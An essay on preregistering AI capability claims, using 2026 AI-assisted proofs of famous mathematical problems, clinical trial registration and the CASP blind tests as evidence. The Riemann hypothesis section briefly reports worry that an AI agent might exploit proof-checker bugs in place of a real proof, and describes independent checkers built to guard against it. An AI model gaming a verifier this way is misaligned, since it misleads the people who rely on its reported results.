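Even a complete list would come from the developer. OpenAI calculated the figure of "about 4,000" from its own records, and there is no particular reason to think it is wrong, but an outsider who suspected that the real number was 8,000 could not check. Checking would require a log of every run, giving the time, problem, model version, prompt, cost and outcome. An auditor would also have to make sure that the log was complete. They could do this by comparing it with the company's computing records, where 4,000 unlogged runs of several hours each should be noticeable.

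Even an honest and complete log wouldn't settle which runs should count toward the success rate. AI companies test their models continuously, so a set of problems often has no natural beginning or end. Suppose a company tries three batches of 2,000 problems over a year, improving its system each time, and solves 40, 100 and 300 of them. It could report only the third batch, for a success rate of 15%, and call the first two development work, or it could report all three, for a rate of 7.3%. The 15% figure may well be a better guide to the current system, but if the third batch had gone badly, the company could have called that one development work too.

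The October release raises this question. It includes the solution to one of the combinatorics problems, and OpenAI began working on those problems in July. Readers would need to know whether the 4,000 also include the rest of that set, particularly the 11 problems for which the organisers rejected OpenAI's answers, and whether a problem that two successive models failed to solve counts once or twice. OpenAI may have good answers, but if it chose them after seeing the results, it could have reached a flattering total without anyone intending to mislead.

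Publishing the whole log solves much of the problem, because readers who disagree with the company about which attempts count can make their own count. A bare total doesn't allow this, and for exploratory work a full log may be the best that anyone can do. But someone still has to decide when the log starts, which models it covers and whether a short trial run deserves an entry. If a company makes those decisions after the results are in, it can choose which failures to leave out. Announcing a start date and a definition of an attempt before the first run prevents this. That is a form of preregistration, though a much lighter commitment than naming every problem in advance.

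## The case that landmark results stand on their own, and what famous problem lists add

A log of attempts is most useful when an AI system solves a problem nobody had heard of. When the problem is famous, many people see no need for a log or a register. The developer can't have devised an easy problem to suit its system, because mathematicians posed the problem decades before the system existed. The developer also can't exaggerate the solution's importance, because other people had already called the problem important and had often spent years failing to solve it. And a correct proof remains correct however many other problems the system failed to solve.

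Famous problem lists make this argument better, because they do some of the work of preregistration by accident.

### Lists that predate the systems

In August 1900, the mathematician David Hilbert gave a lecture in Paris describing 23 problems for the new century. In May 2000, also in Paris, the Clay Mathematics Institute announced a $7 million fund for solutions to seven problems (Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles, *The Millennium Prize Problems*). Both lists include the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*.

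Erdős offered cash prizes for many of his own problems, generally larger ones for problems he thought harder. The amounts therefore show how difficult he expected each problem to be before anyone had solved it.

All three lists are public and dated, and their writers had no AI system to promote. The lists differ in precision. Hilbert's sixth problem asks for an axiomatic treatment of physics, and nobody could say exactly what would complete it. Each Clay problem has an official description, and the institute won't consider a paper that doesn't answer the specific questions in it, even if it answers closely related ones.

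### The Clay rules

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), solvers cannot apply for a prize and must instead publish their work in a refereed outlet of worldwide repute, with named editors and a published process for sending papers to suitable experts. The institute can relax these conditions if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is probably correct.

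Other mathematicians then have at least two years to examine the solution before the institute judges whether mathematicians worldwide generally accept it. The institute may consider how many independent researchers have written about the work, how many conferences have discussed it, and what awards it has received. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. After the committee reports, the institute can give the $1 million to one person, divide it among several, or give nothing. If the solution depends crucially on insights that someone else published earlier, the institute may include that person in the award.

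The rules on counterexamples deal with solutions that exploit a badly worded problem. For Navier–Stokes and for P versus NP, a question about the limits of efficient computation, an answer in either direction goes through the standard procedure. For the other problems, a counterexample can win the full prize only if it effectively resolves the question. If the problem survives rewording or the exclusion of a special case, the author may get a small award from separate funds. An AI agent that tries every reading of a statement, as one did with Erdős problem 741, could easily find a counterexample of this less interesting kind.

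The institute makes nearly all these decisions at its sole discretion. It gives no reasons and normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years. That much discretion would be a serious flaw in a company's test of its own system, but it is less of a problem here because the institute has no obvious interest in making a particular AI company look good.

The Clay list fixes two of the eight things that a plan for a capability test should fix: the exact problem and, in outline, the grading rule. It also records that experts thought the problem important, which a company can't do convincingly for itself. It doesn't fix the model, the budget, the number of attempts, the permitted help or a stopping rule, and nobody has to report a failure. The Clay Mathematics Institute also set no time limit, so a failed attempt can always be followed by another.

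AI systems helped to resolve three famous problems in 2026, and the cases show how much these gaps matter.

### Unit distances

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

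The proof is close to ideal evidence that an AI can produce such a result at least once. The conjecture was 80 years old, so nobody could suspect OpenAI of wording it to suit its model, and people outside the company checked the proof. But the proof doesn't show how many problems OpenAI tried or how much it spent.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official description contains four statements, and proving any one of them resolves the problem. In statements A and B the flow always stays smooth, and in C and D it can break down. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In the proof, a smooth external force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a shrinking, accelerating vortex.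 An internal model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

The external force caused some disagreement. Scientific American reported that the proof solves the problem as written, but that some may call it a loophole because many experts imagine the problem without such a force. The list's official wording allows a force, so OpenAI answered the question the institute had asked. Without fixed wording, each side could have chosen the version that suited it. This doesn't settle whether the institute asked the best question, and mathematicians can still work on the version without a force.

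OpenAI gave more detail about how it found the proof than it had for its ten results in August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium Problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, plus "a few other high-impact problems" and some easier ones, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents resolved that question in about 50 hours.

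The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium Problems, gave them the Euler solution, and switched to a further-trained version of the model when one became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass useful ideas between groups of agents. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

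The model, the budget and the amount of help all changed during the attempt, in response to how well it was going. This is a sensible way to do research, and it casts no doubt on the proof. But it would be a poor way to run a test, because without a single set of conditions from start to finish, it is impossible to say what the model's chance of success was.

The cost figures have a similar problem. Resolving Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens, but the whole effort took about 300 billion. Binder's $2.7 million estimate covers only Navier–Stokes. If the other tokens cost the same, OpenAI spent about $6.2 million to get the Navier–Stokes and Euler results.

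According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI's agents also relied heavily on an earlier strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already produced singularities using forces that were not smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the pair the heroes of the story.

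A second team had built on the same strategy. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to resolve the Euler question with an external force. The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort turned out to be about their work. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen that work before its release. It also said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. An outsider can't check either statement from the proof, and a fixed problem statement doesn't protect against this kind of contamination.

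### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any referee could read, so verifying it depended on the computer checks.

Those checks were unusually thorough. Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that specialists had vetted. Alpöge therefore didn't write the statement he had to prove, which is about as close to preregistration as a theorem can get. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day, and that two independent tools confirmed it proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written programs then accepted the proof.

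The separate programs were there in case Lean itself had a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked to. His answer was con-leche, a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists con-leche among the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on his university's computers and found no errors.

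Alpöge's share of the work is much less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the note that came with the proof, in which Alpöge says he had the pair combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting and guided them to the matching situation in the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The note's timeline of advances starts with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends about six weeks later, so a rival company's work contributed too.

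Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, concludes that the proof required extensive human guidance and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found it alone. Alpöge's note supports the first claim, at least for the early stages. The second is harder to establish because it is about what would have happened without him. Anthropic disclosed an earlier attempt in which somebody asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis and it improved a related result instead, which is some evidence for the claim. But a better model or more computing power may also have contributed to the later success. A proper test would give the same model the same budget with and without a mathematician of Alpöge's ability.

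In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), is more cautious. He thinks Alpöge may be better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI. He doesn't know how much of that is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power, though he assumes it is some of both. That seems right given the public evidence. The proof shows that Alpöge and Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis together, but it doesn't show what either could have done with a different partner.

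### Would the Clay Institute pay?

The Clay Mathematics Institute has responded to both results without saying whether work done with AI can win a prize. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's process was deliberately unhurried. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), of 4 December, called the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and said that the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute acknowledged that it had written its rules when computers and formal proofs played a much smaller part in mathematics, but said that the principles behind them remained valid.

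The existing rules allow a prize. They refer to the recipient as a "person", so a model could hardly qualify, but they don't exclude a person who used one. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes, but the institute takes no applications, so that statement doesn't formally decide whether a prize is awarded. The rule about earlier insights might let Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa share an award. For the Riemann hypothesis, the two-year wait won't begin until a qualifying outlet publishes a solution. If that happened this month, the institute could not award the prize before December 2028.

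General acceptance may be the harder condition to meet. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from three AI systems. The 22 November draft was 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses it didn't prove outright. Brian Conrad, another number theorist, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, arguing that a proof can now exist before anyone understands it and that mathematicians can start reading it once they have it.

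The institute created the prizes to advance human mathematics, so it has good reasons to wait until people understand the proof. Someone who only wants to know what AI systems can do doesn't need to wait, because the computer checks have already shown that the theorem is true.

### How much one famous solution reveals

The landmark argument works for existence claims. It is weaker when people use one solution to judge a system's general capability, because it then matters how many famous problems the developer could have announced instead.

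Suppose a weak system has a 1% chance of solving any given famous problem and a strong system has a 50% chance. For simplicity, assume that success on one problem doesn't affect the chance of success on another. A reader who hears of a solution wants to know which kind of system produced it. The last column shows how many times more likely each outcome is with the strong system.

| What the reader learns | Weak system | Strong system | Ratio |
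|---|---|---|---|
| It solved the one problem named in advance | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| It solved at least one of six listed problems | 5.9% | 98% | 17 |
| It solved at least one of 300 problems on various lists | 95% | almost 100% | 1.05 |
| It solved exactly one of six and failed on five | 5.7% | 9.4% | 1.6 |

Solving the one problem named in advance is strong evidence of a strong system, but solving any one problem from a pool of 300 is almost no evidence, because a weak system would usually manage that too. Yet the announcement could be identical in both cases, and either problem could have been public for a century.

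A pool of 300 problems is plausible. Google DeepMind tried 700 Erdős problems in a single trial, and a developer can add the unsolved parts of Hilbert's list, the Clay problems and many others. Several companies are also working on such problems at the same time. Even if each company tried only a few famous problems and reported its results honestly, the public would mostly hear about the attempts that succeeded.

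The last row of the table shows why failures matter even with a short, famous list. Six Millennium Problems were open when OpenAI started on 1 September, and a week later it announced a solution to one. Knowing about the other five reduces the ratio from 17 to 1.6. Judging OpenAI's model by the lower ratio would be too harsh, because the researchers moved agents away from the other problems before those attempts were finished. Still, "an AI solved a Millennium Problem" sounds more impressive than "an AI solved one of the six Millennium Problems it tried", and OpenAI deserves credit for making the second description possible.

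The Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for the top row. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that people could reasonably have dismissed earlier successes as AI solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He says this explanation no longer works because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other challenge, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

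This is the best argument for letting landmarks stand on their own, and it is largely persuasive. A warning sign only has to show that something can be done, so it hardly matters that the attempt was expensive or that an expert helped, provided that others could afford the same attempt and find similar help. The weak point is the phrase "most often". Nobody kept a register of the challenges people named, so the claim rests on memory, and if P versus NP had been solved first, many people would surely have remembered naming that. The Clay list doesn't depend on memory, but it supports only the second row of the table, since it includes seven problems without ranking them.

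Yudkowsky also expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI. He may be right, but this is a prediction about many other tasks, and checking it would take tests on those tasks. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't evidence about all of them, even if the problem was named in advance.

A developer could make a famous list much more informative with little effort. On 1 September, OpenAI could have posted the names of the problems it was about to try, the model it would use and the date it would report back. Readers would then have known which problems the "few other high-impact problems" were. If OpenAI had wanted to keep its plans from rivals, it could have posted a hash of the list instead.

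## Does registration change what gets reported? The evidence from clinical trials

Nobody has required AI developers to name problems before attempting them, so the best evidence on whether such a rule would work comes from medicine. Drug companies, like AI developers, have a reason to publicise their successes and keep quiet about their failures. Since 2005, journal editors and then lawmakers have tried to prevent this selective reporting by making researchers register trials in advance.

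### The missing antidepressant trials

A company seeking approval to sell a new drug in the United States must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA sees the plans before the trials start, so its files show how many trials the company ran and what it planned to measure.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared these files with the medical journals. They covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total.

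| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals reported 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. According to the FDA, only 38 of the full set of 74 trials (51%) did. The drugs' effect also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's full data.

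Unpublished trials account for only about half of the gap between 51% and 94%. The rest comes from 11 trials that researchers published but described too favourably. If the journals had presented these trials as the FDA judged them, 37 of the 51 published trials would have been positive, or 73%. Similarly, a developer who disclosed every attempt could still mislead readers by changing what counts as a success.

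Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or the journals had rejected them. The FDA had recorded each trial in advance, but this did little for doctors, who mostly relied on the journals.

### What the rules require

A trial usually measures many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and side effects. Under the registration rules, researchers must enter the trial in a public registry and name its primary outcome before they enrol patients. The primary outcome is the main measurement they will use to judge the treatment. They also list the secondary outcomes. The registry keeps earlier versions of each entry, so anyone can see whether the researchers changed the primary outcome later.

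Naming one outcome in advance serves the same purpose as naming graph theory in advance. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result on any one outcome by luck. If researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes, they have about a 40% chance of at least one such result (1 − 0.95^10). Real outcomes are related, so the true figure is usually lower, but still well above 5%. Replacing the planned outcome with a better-looking one is called outcome switching.

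Researchers were slow to use ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, after it opened in 2000. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that it would make advance registration a condition of publication, so researchers who didn't register risked spending years on a trial that no leading journal would publish. The next year, the registration rate rose by 73% in five months, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up to the 2008 study.

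A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and added a duty to report results. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) summarises the current rules, which the government detailed in 2016. Results are generally due within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers finish collecting data on the primary outcome. The duty applies even if the drug never reaches the market. A February 2020 court ruling extended it to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

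### Reporting before and after registration

In their follow-up, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged half of these trials positive, about the same proportion as before. Journals reported seven of the 15 unsuccessful trials (47%) as unsuccessful, compared with four of 37 (11%) for the older drugs, on a slightly revised count. Journals never published six of the other eight newer trials. The last two appeared only in a joint paper, which reached a positive result by departing from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out.

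The follow-up's list of trials gives registry numbers for eight of the 15 unsuccessful trials. All eight were published in a journal, although two appeared only in the misleading joint paper. Only one of the seven trials without a number was published. This difference would fit with registration making trials harder to hide, but five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, so decisions about that one product could explain most of it.

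Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement. They also note that antidepressant makers had faced lawsuits and heavy scrutiny, which might have improved reporting even without the rules.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a much larger change in 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. From 2000 onwards, only two of 25 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

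The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the secondary results. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to present that measure as their main result, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, not far below the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin consider several other explanations. Newer trials might have compared treatments with effective drugs instead of placebos, but the share using placebos barely changed, from 60% to 64%. Nearly all the later trials had some industry funding, but that is also an unlikely cause because it would normally push results toward the positive.

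Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it more difficult for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute had also become more involved in designing and running trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they can't show registration caused the change.

Funding for 18 of the study's 25 later trials began before 2000, so researchers probably registered many of them on ClinicalTrials.gov partway through. Late registration can still stop researchers from switching outcomes once they see the results, but it can't explain a difference in how they planned the trials. And since all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000.

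The antidepressant studies are better evidence about reporting, even though the change was smaller, because the FDA's verdict gives an independent account of what each trial found. In the heart-disease study, a fall in the number of positive trials could mean that researchers had become more honest or that the treatments offered less benefit over ordinary care.

### Outcome switching in leading journals

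A registry entry does little to prevent outcome switching unless somebody compares it with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, using a protocol or registry entry dated before each trial started. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers disclosed the change.

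Even by this generous standard, the papers correctly reported only 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. Thirteen papers left out at least one planned primary outcome. The papers also included 365 new outcomes, more than five per trial, without labeling them as new.

All five journals had endorsed a reporting guideline that requires researchers to disclose such changes. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter for each of the 58 trials that broke it, and the journals published 23. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter. The Lancet published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. Editors at the New England Journal said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, which largely defeats the purpose of fixing outcomes in advance.

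Goldacre and colleagues didn't assess whether the changes made the treatments look better, and some may have had harmless reasons. But they cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of this question, in which switching favoured significant results in half the trials. In a sample of 105 depression trials that includes Turner's original 74, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* identifies ten unsuccessful trials that appeared as successes in journals because researchers omitted or switched outcomes. Readers couldn't have discovered this without the FDA's files.

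Checking took between one and seven hours per trial, far less work than running one. It was also accurate. Goldacre and colleagues published all their working, and readers found only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they had reported. The journals could have made the same checks before publication, but a journal can require a registration number without anyone reading the registry entry.

### Late and missing results

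Many researchers also fail to report their results on time. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the trials most likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. It had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. The agency didn't disclose which years it had examined (King & Spalding, *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results*), so the figure doesn't show whether compliance is improving.

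Some results missing from trial registries are available elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted summary results in the registry for 46%. Within five years, they had reported some results for 81% of the trials in the registry, a journal article, or a conference abstract.

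Researchers with no legal duty to report results post them on the registry much less often. In October 2020, ClinicalTrials.gov had no results for about nine in ten of the trials that thirty UK universities had completed more than 395 days earlier. US law covered only four of these trials. The comparison with the FDA's 29.6% is rough, since the universities may have published results elsewhere, but it suggests that the legal duty makes a large difference.

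The duty seems to have had this effect with very little enforcement. The FDA first sends a warning called a pre-notice and can then issue a public notice of noncompliance. If the researcher or company doesn't correct the violation within 30 days, the FDA can seek a fine of up to $10,000 a day. It issued its first notice in April 2021, when the law was 14 years old, according to the CITI Program, a provider of research training. As of April 2026, it had fined no one in the previous five years, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. It has continued to issue notices, most recently to the companies Duchesnay and Addex in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

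Because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance, outsiders have taken over some of the monitoring. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford runs *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website that lists overdue trials. Turner and colleagues used it to estimate that the government could have collected more than $5 billion in fines. The institute can name the sponsors of overdue trials only because the law requires them to register their trials first.

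### Accepting a study before its results exist

Some journals go further and decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes this format, the Registered Report, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. This gives the researchers much less reason to hide a disappointing result or make it look better.

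The best-known evidence comes from psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the first hypothesis tested in published Registered Reports with the first tested in 152 ordinary papers. Researchers reported support for that hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. *Study preregistration* lists these figures alongside several similar comparisons.

The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. Suppose every hypothesis in the ordinary papers was true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a common target in research design. Only about 80% of the studies should then have found support. A rate of 96% means that either the studies were much more powerful than that, or researchers and journals were leaving out or reworking many of the failures.

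Some of the difference between 96% and 44% may not be due to the format. Researchers may choose a Registered Report when they expect a null result, since guaranteed publication is most useful to them then. They also often use the format to repeat earlier studies whose findings they doubt. Doubtful hypotheses would produce fewer positive results under any publishing rules.

Other comparisons found smaller differences. Two that mixed Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies found positive results in 64% and 48% of them, against 79% and 66% of the comparison studies. When researchers left out Registered Reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, the rates were almost the same, at 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which would help them detect real effects, so preregistration may still have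 prevented some false positives. The researchers also had to count results somewhat differently in the two groups. Even so, the finding suggests that posting a plan achieves much less by itself than a journal's promise to publish the result.

### What AI announcements lack

Registration in medicine has depended on a gatekeeper who can refuse something researchers want, a public record made in advance, and someone who compares that record with the published result. When one of these was missing, the others were much less effective. The FDA had the record and could refuse approval, but doctors were misled until Turner and colleagues compared the record with the published results. Journals could refuse papers and had access to a public registry, but they often didn't check it.

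An AI company can announce on its own website that its model has proved a theorem without approval from a regulator or anyone else. If a journal later demands a registration number, that can't undo the publicity. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its October release could make recommendations, but they couldn't delay the release when OpenAI rejected a recommendation.

Some AI claims have part of the public record that a trial registry provides. The Clay list and Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis fixed the question in advance, much as a registry entry fixes the primary outcome, but neither records failed attempts.

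Plenty of people are willing to make comparisons, as the rapid checks of the Riemann proof showed. But they usually have no list of attempts to compare an announcement with, whereas Goldacre and colleagues had dated plans and Turner and colleagues had the FDA's files.

The medical evidence applies mainly to rate claims, because a single trial can be positive by chance, while a correct proof can't mislead in that way. For rate claims, an AI registry would be harder to enforce than a medical one, because attempts are much easier to hide than trials. A trial involves hospitals, ethics committees and often hundreds of patients, so many people outside the company know about it. But a company can try a model on 500 problems overnight, and perhaps only a few employees will know. A registry for AI claims would therefore need the same audit of computing records that a full log of attempts would need.

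## Can a blind test run by outsiders measure progress? The evidence from protein structure prediction

Since 1994, biologists who predict the shapes of proteins have tested their methods in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Outsiders supply the problems and keep the answers secret until every team has submitted its predictions. This safeguard doesn't depend on a register of attempts, because teams can practise as much as they like beforehand but can't check their work on the test problems.

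A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can fairly easily find the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, but finding the shape by experiment is slow and often fails. For half a century, researchers therefore tried to compute the shape from the sequence.

### Claims of success before 1994

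In the early 1990s, researchers seemed to be making rapid progress in predicting protein structures, but their methods did much worse when biologists tried to use them. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) suggests that some of the reported successes were "postdiction", or predictions of structures the researchers already knew. According to *CASP and Other Community-Wide Assessments to Advance the Field of Structure Prediction* (Gu and Bourne), users' concern about over-optimistic claims was part of the reason for a blind test.

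Postdiction, or "predicting" a result that is already known, doesn't require dishonesty. In the 2005 article *Prices for Ingenuity*, the biochemist David Baker compared it to trying to predict yesterday's weather. A clever researcher who keeps adjusting a model will eventually reproduce a known result, even if the model captures nothing true about proteins.

Most methods did poorly in the first CASP round, in 1994. Lupas and colleagues describe the predictions for proteins without known relatives as essentially random. Only copying the structure of a related protein worked reliably, and attempts to refine the copy with physics seemed to make it worse. After the second round, the New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". The methods looked worse in the first round than they had before because researchers could no longer see the answers before making their predictions.

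### How a round works

Laboratories that have solved a structure, or soon will, offer it to the organisers as a target. The laboratories must keep the data out of papers, conference materials and the Protein Data Bank (the public archive of structures) until the teams have finished. In return, CASP invites them to co-author a paper about the targets.

The organisers then publish the sequence and set a deadline. In the 2026 round, automatic servers have 72 hours for most targets and teams that use human judgement have two weeks, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. Each team may usually submit up to five models of a structure. Short deadlines reduce the risk of leaks. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) report in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that organisers of the 2006 round had to cancel four targets because information about them came out early.

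Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structures. In 2006, they didn't learn the teams' names until they had presented their results to each other and the organisers. In the latest round, assessors can't compete in the area they judge (CASP, 2026). The organisers publish all the predictions and scores, including the bad ones, and don't let a team speak at the conference unless it describes its method. CASP has no legal powers, but it can withhold something that researchers want, much as medical journals did when they made registration a condition of publication.

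These rules cover most of what a plan for a capability test has to fix.

| What to fix | What CASP does |
|---|---|
| Exact problem statements | Publishes the sequence of each target |
| Model version | Lets teams choose their methods, but requires a description |
| Budget for each attempt | Sets a deadline |
| Number of attempts | Usually accepts up to five models, with one marked as the team's first choice |
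| Permitted human help | Separates automatic servers from expert teams |
| Grading rule | Keeps standard scores, but lets assessors add others |
| Stopping rule | Sets the dates of the season in advance |
| Duty to report failures | Publishes every team's results itself |

Even with a deadline, a rich team can use far more computing power than its rivals, but this matters less in CASP than it would in a test of mathematical proofs. A team with a proof checker can run a model 500 times and submit the one proof that passes. A CASP team can also generate thousands of candidate structures, and many of the best do, but it must choose among them without knowing the answer.

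### The main score

To score a model, assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as possible and measure how far each residue (one amino acid in the chain) is from its true position. They measure this distance in ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a small atom. The main score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions.

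Suppose a protein has 200 residues and a model places them as follows.

| Distance from true position | Residues within that distance | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ångström | 80 | 40% |
| 2 ångströms | 120 | 60% |
| 4 ångströms | 160 | 80% |
| 8 ångströms | 180 | 90% |

The model's GDT_TS is (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 67.5. According to Lupas and colleagues, a score of about 20 is little better than random, and one of about 50 means the overall fold is right. At about 70 the local structure is accurate too, and above 95 the model is as good as one built from experimental data.

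The score gives a model credit for the parts it gets right. Suppose another model places 180 of the 200 residues within 1 ångström of their true positions but puts the other 20, a loose tail, 30 ångströms away from theirs. Its GDT_TS is 90. Its root-mean-square error, another common measure, is about 9.5 ångströms, almost all of it from the tail, because squaring the distances gives large errors more weight. A model that is badly wrong everywhere could have the same root-mean-square error.

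Even a standard score depends on the choice of cut-offs. In 2006, the organisers added a stricter version, with cut-offs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. If the model in the table places 40 residues within half an ångström, it scores only 50 on the stricter version. CASP's assessors can introduce new measures, but where possible they also report the old ones so that readers can see what difference the change makes.

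### AlphaFold as a tested claim

Overall progress nearly stopped for more than a decade after the 2002 round. It resumed when researchers found better ways to use the sequences of related proteins. Residues that tend to mutate together are probably in contact, and neural networks became good at estimating the distances between residues from these patterns.

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold. The program won by a larger margin than usual, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. DeepMind could have announced only those successes, but CASP's full results showed a real, though limited, advance.

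AlphaFold 2, a redesigned program, had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 in 2020. Even on the hardest targets it usually scored above 80, while the best models from other teams scored below 60. This was strong evidence for a claim about the rate of progress, because DeepMind chose neither the proteins nor the grading rule.

The result was so good that the assessors, who knew the team only as group 427, suspected cheating. At a meeting in August 2020, the assessor Nick Grishin said that the group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, added a protein to the test whose structure they had failed to solve for almost a decade. They had X-ray data for it, but such data don't determine a structure without further information, which a sufficiently accurate model can supply. AlphaFold 2's models were accurate enough to solve the structure.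 Other teams' models had roughly the right shape but too many local errors.

Nobody could have leaked the answer for the extra target, because nobody knew it. The target wasn't part of the original plan, but the assessors added it to try to disprove a surprising result, so there is little reason to discount it for being unplanned.

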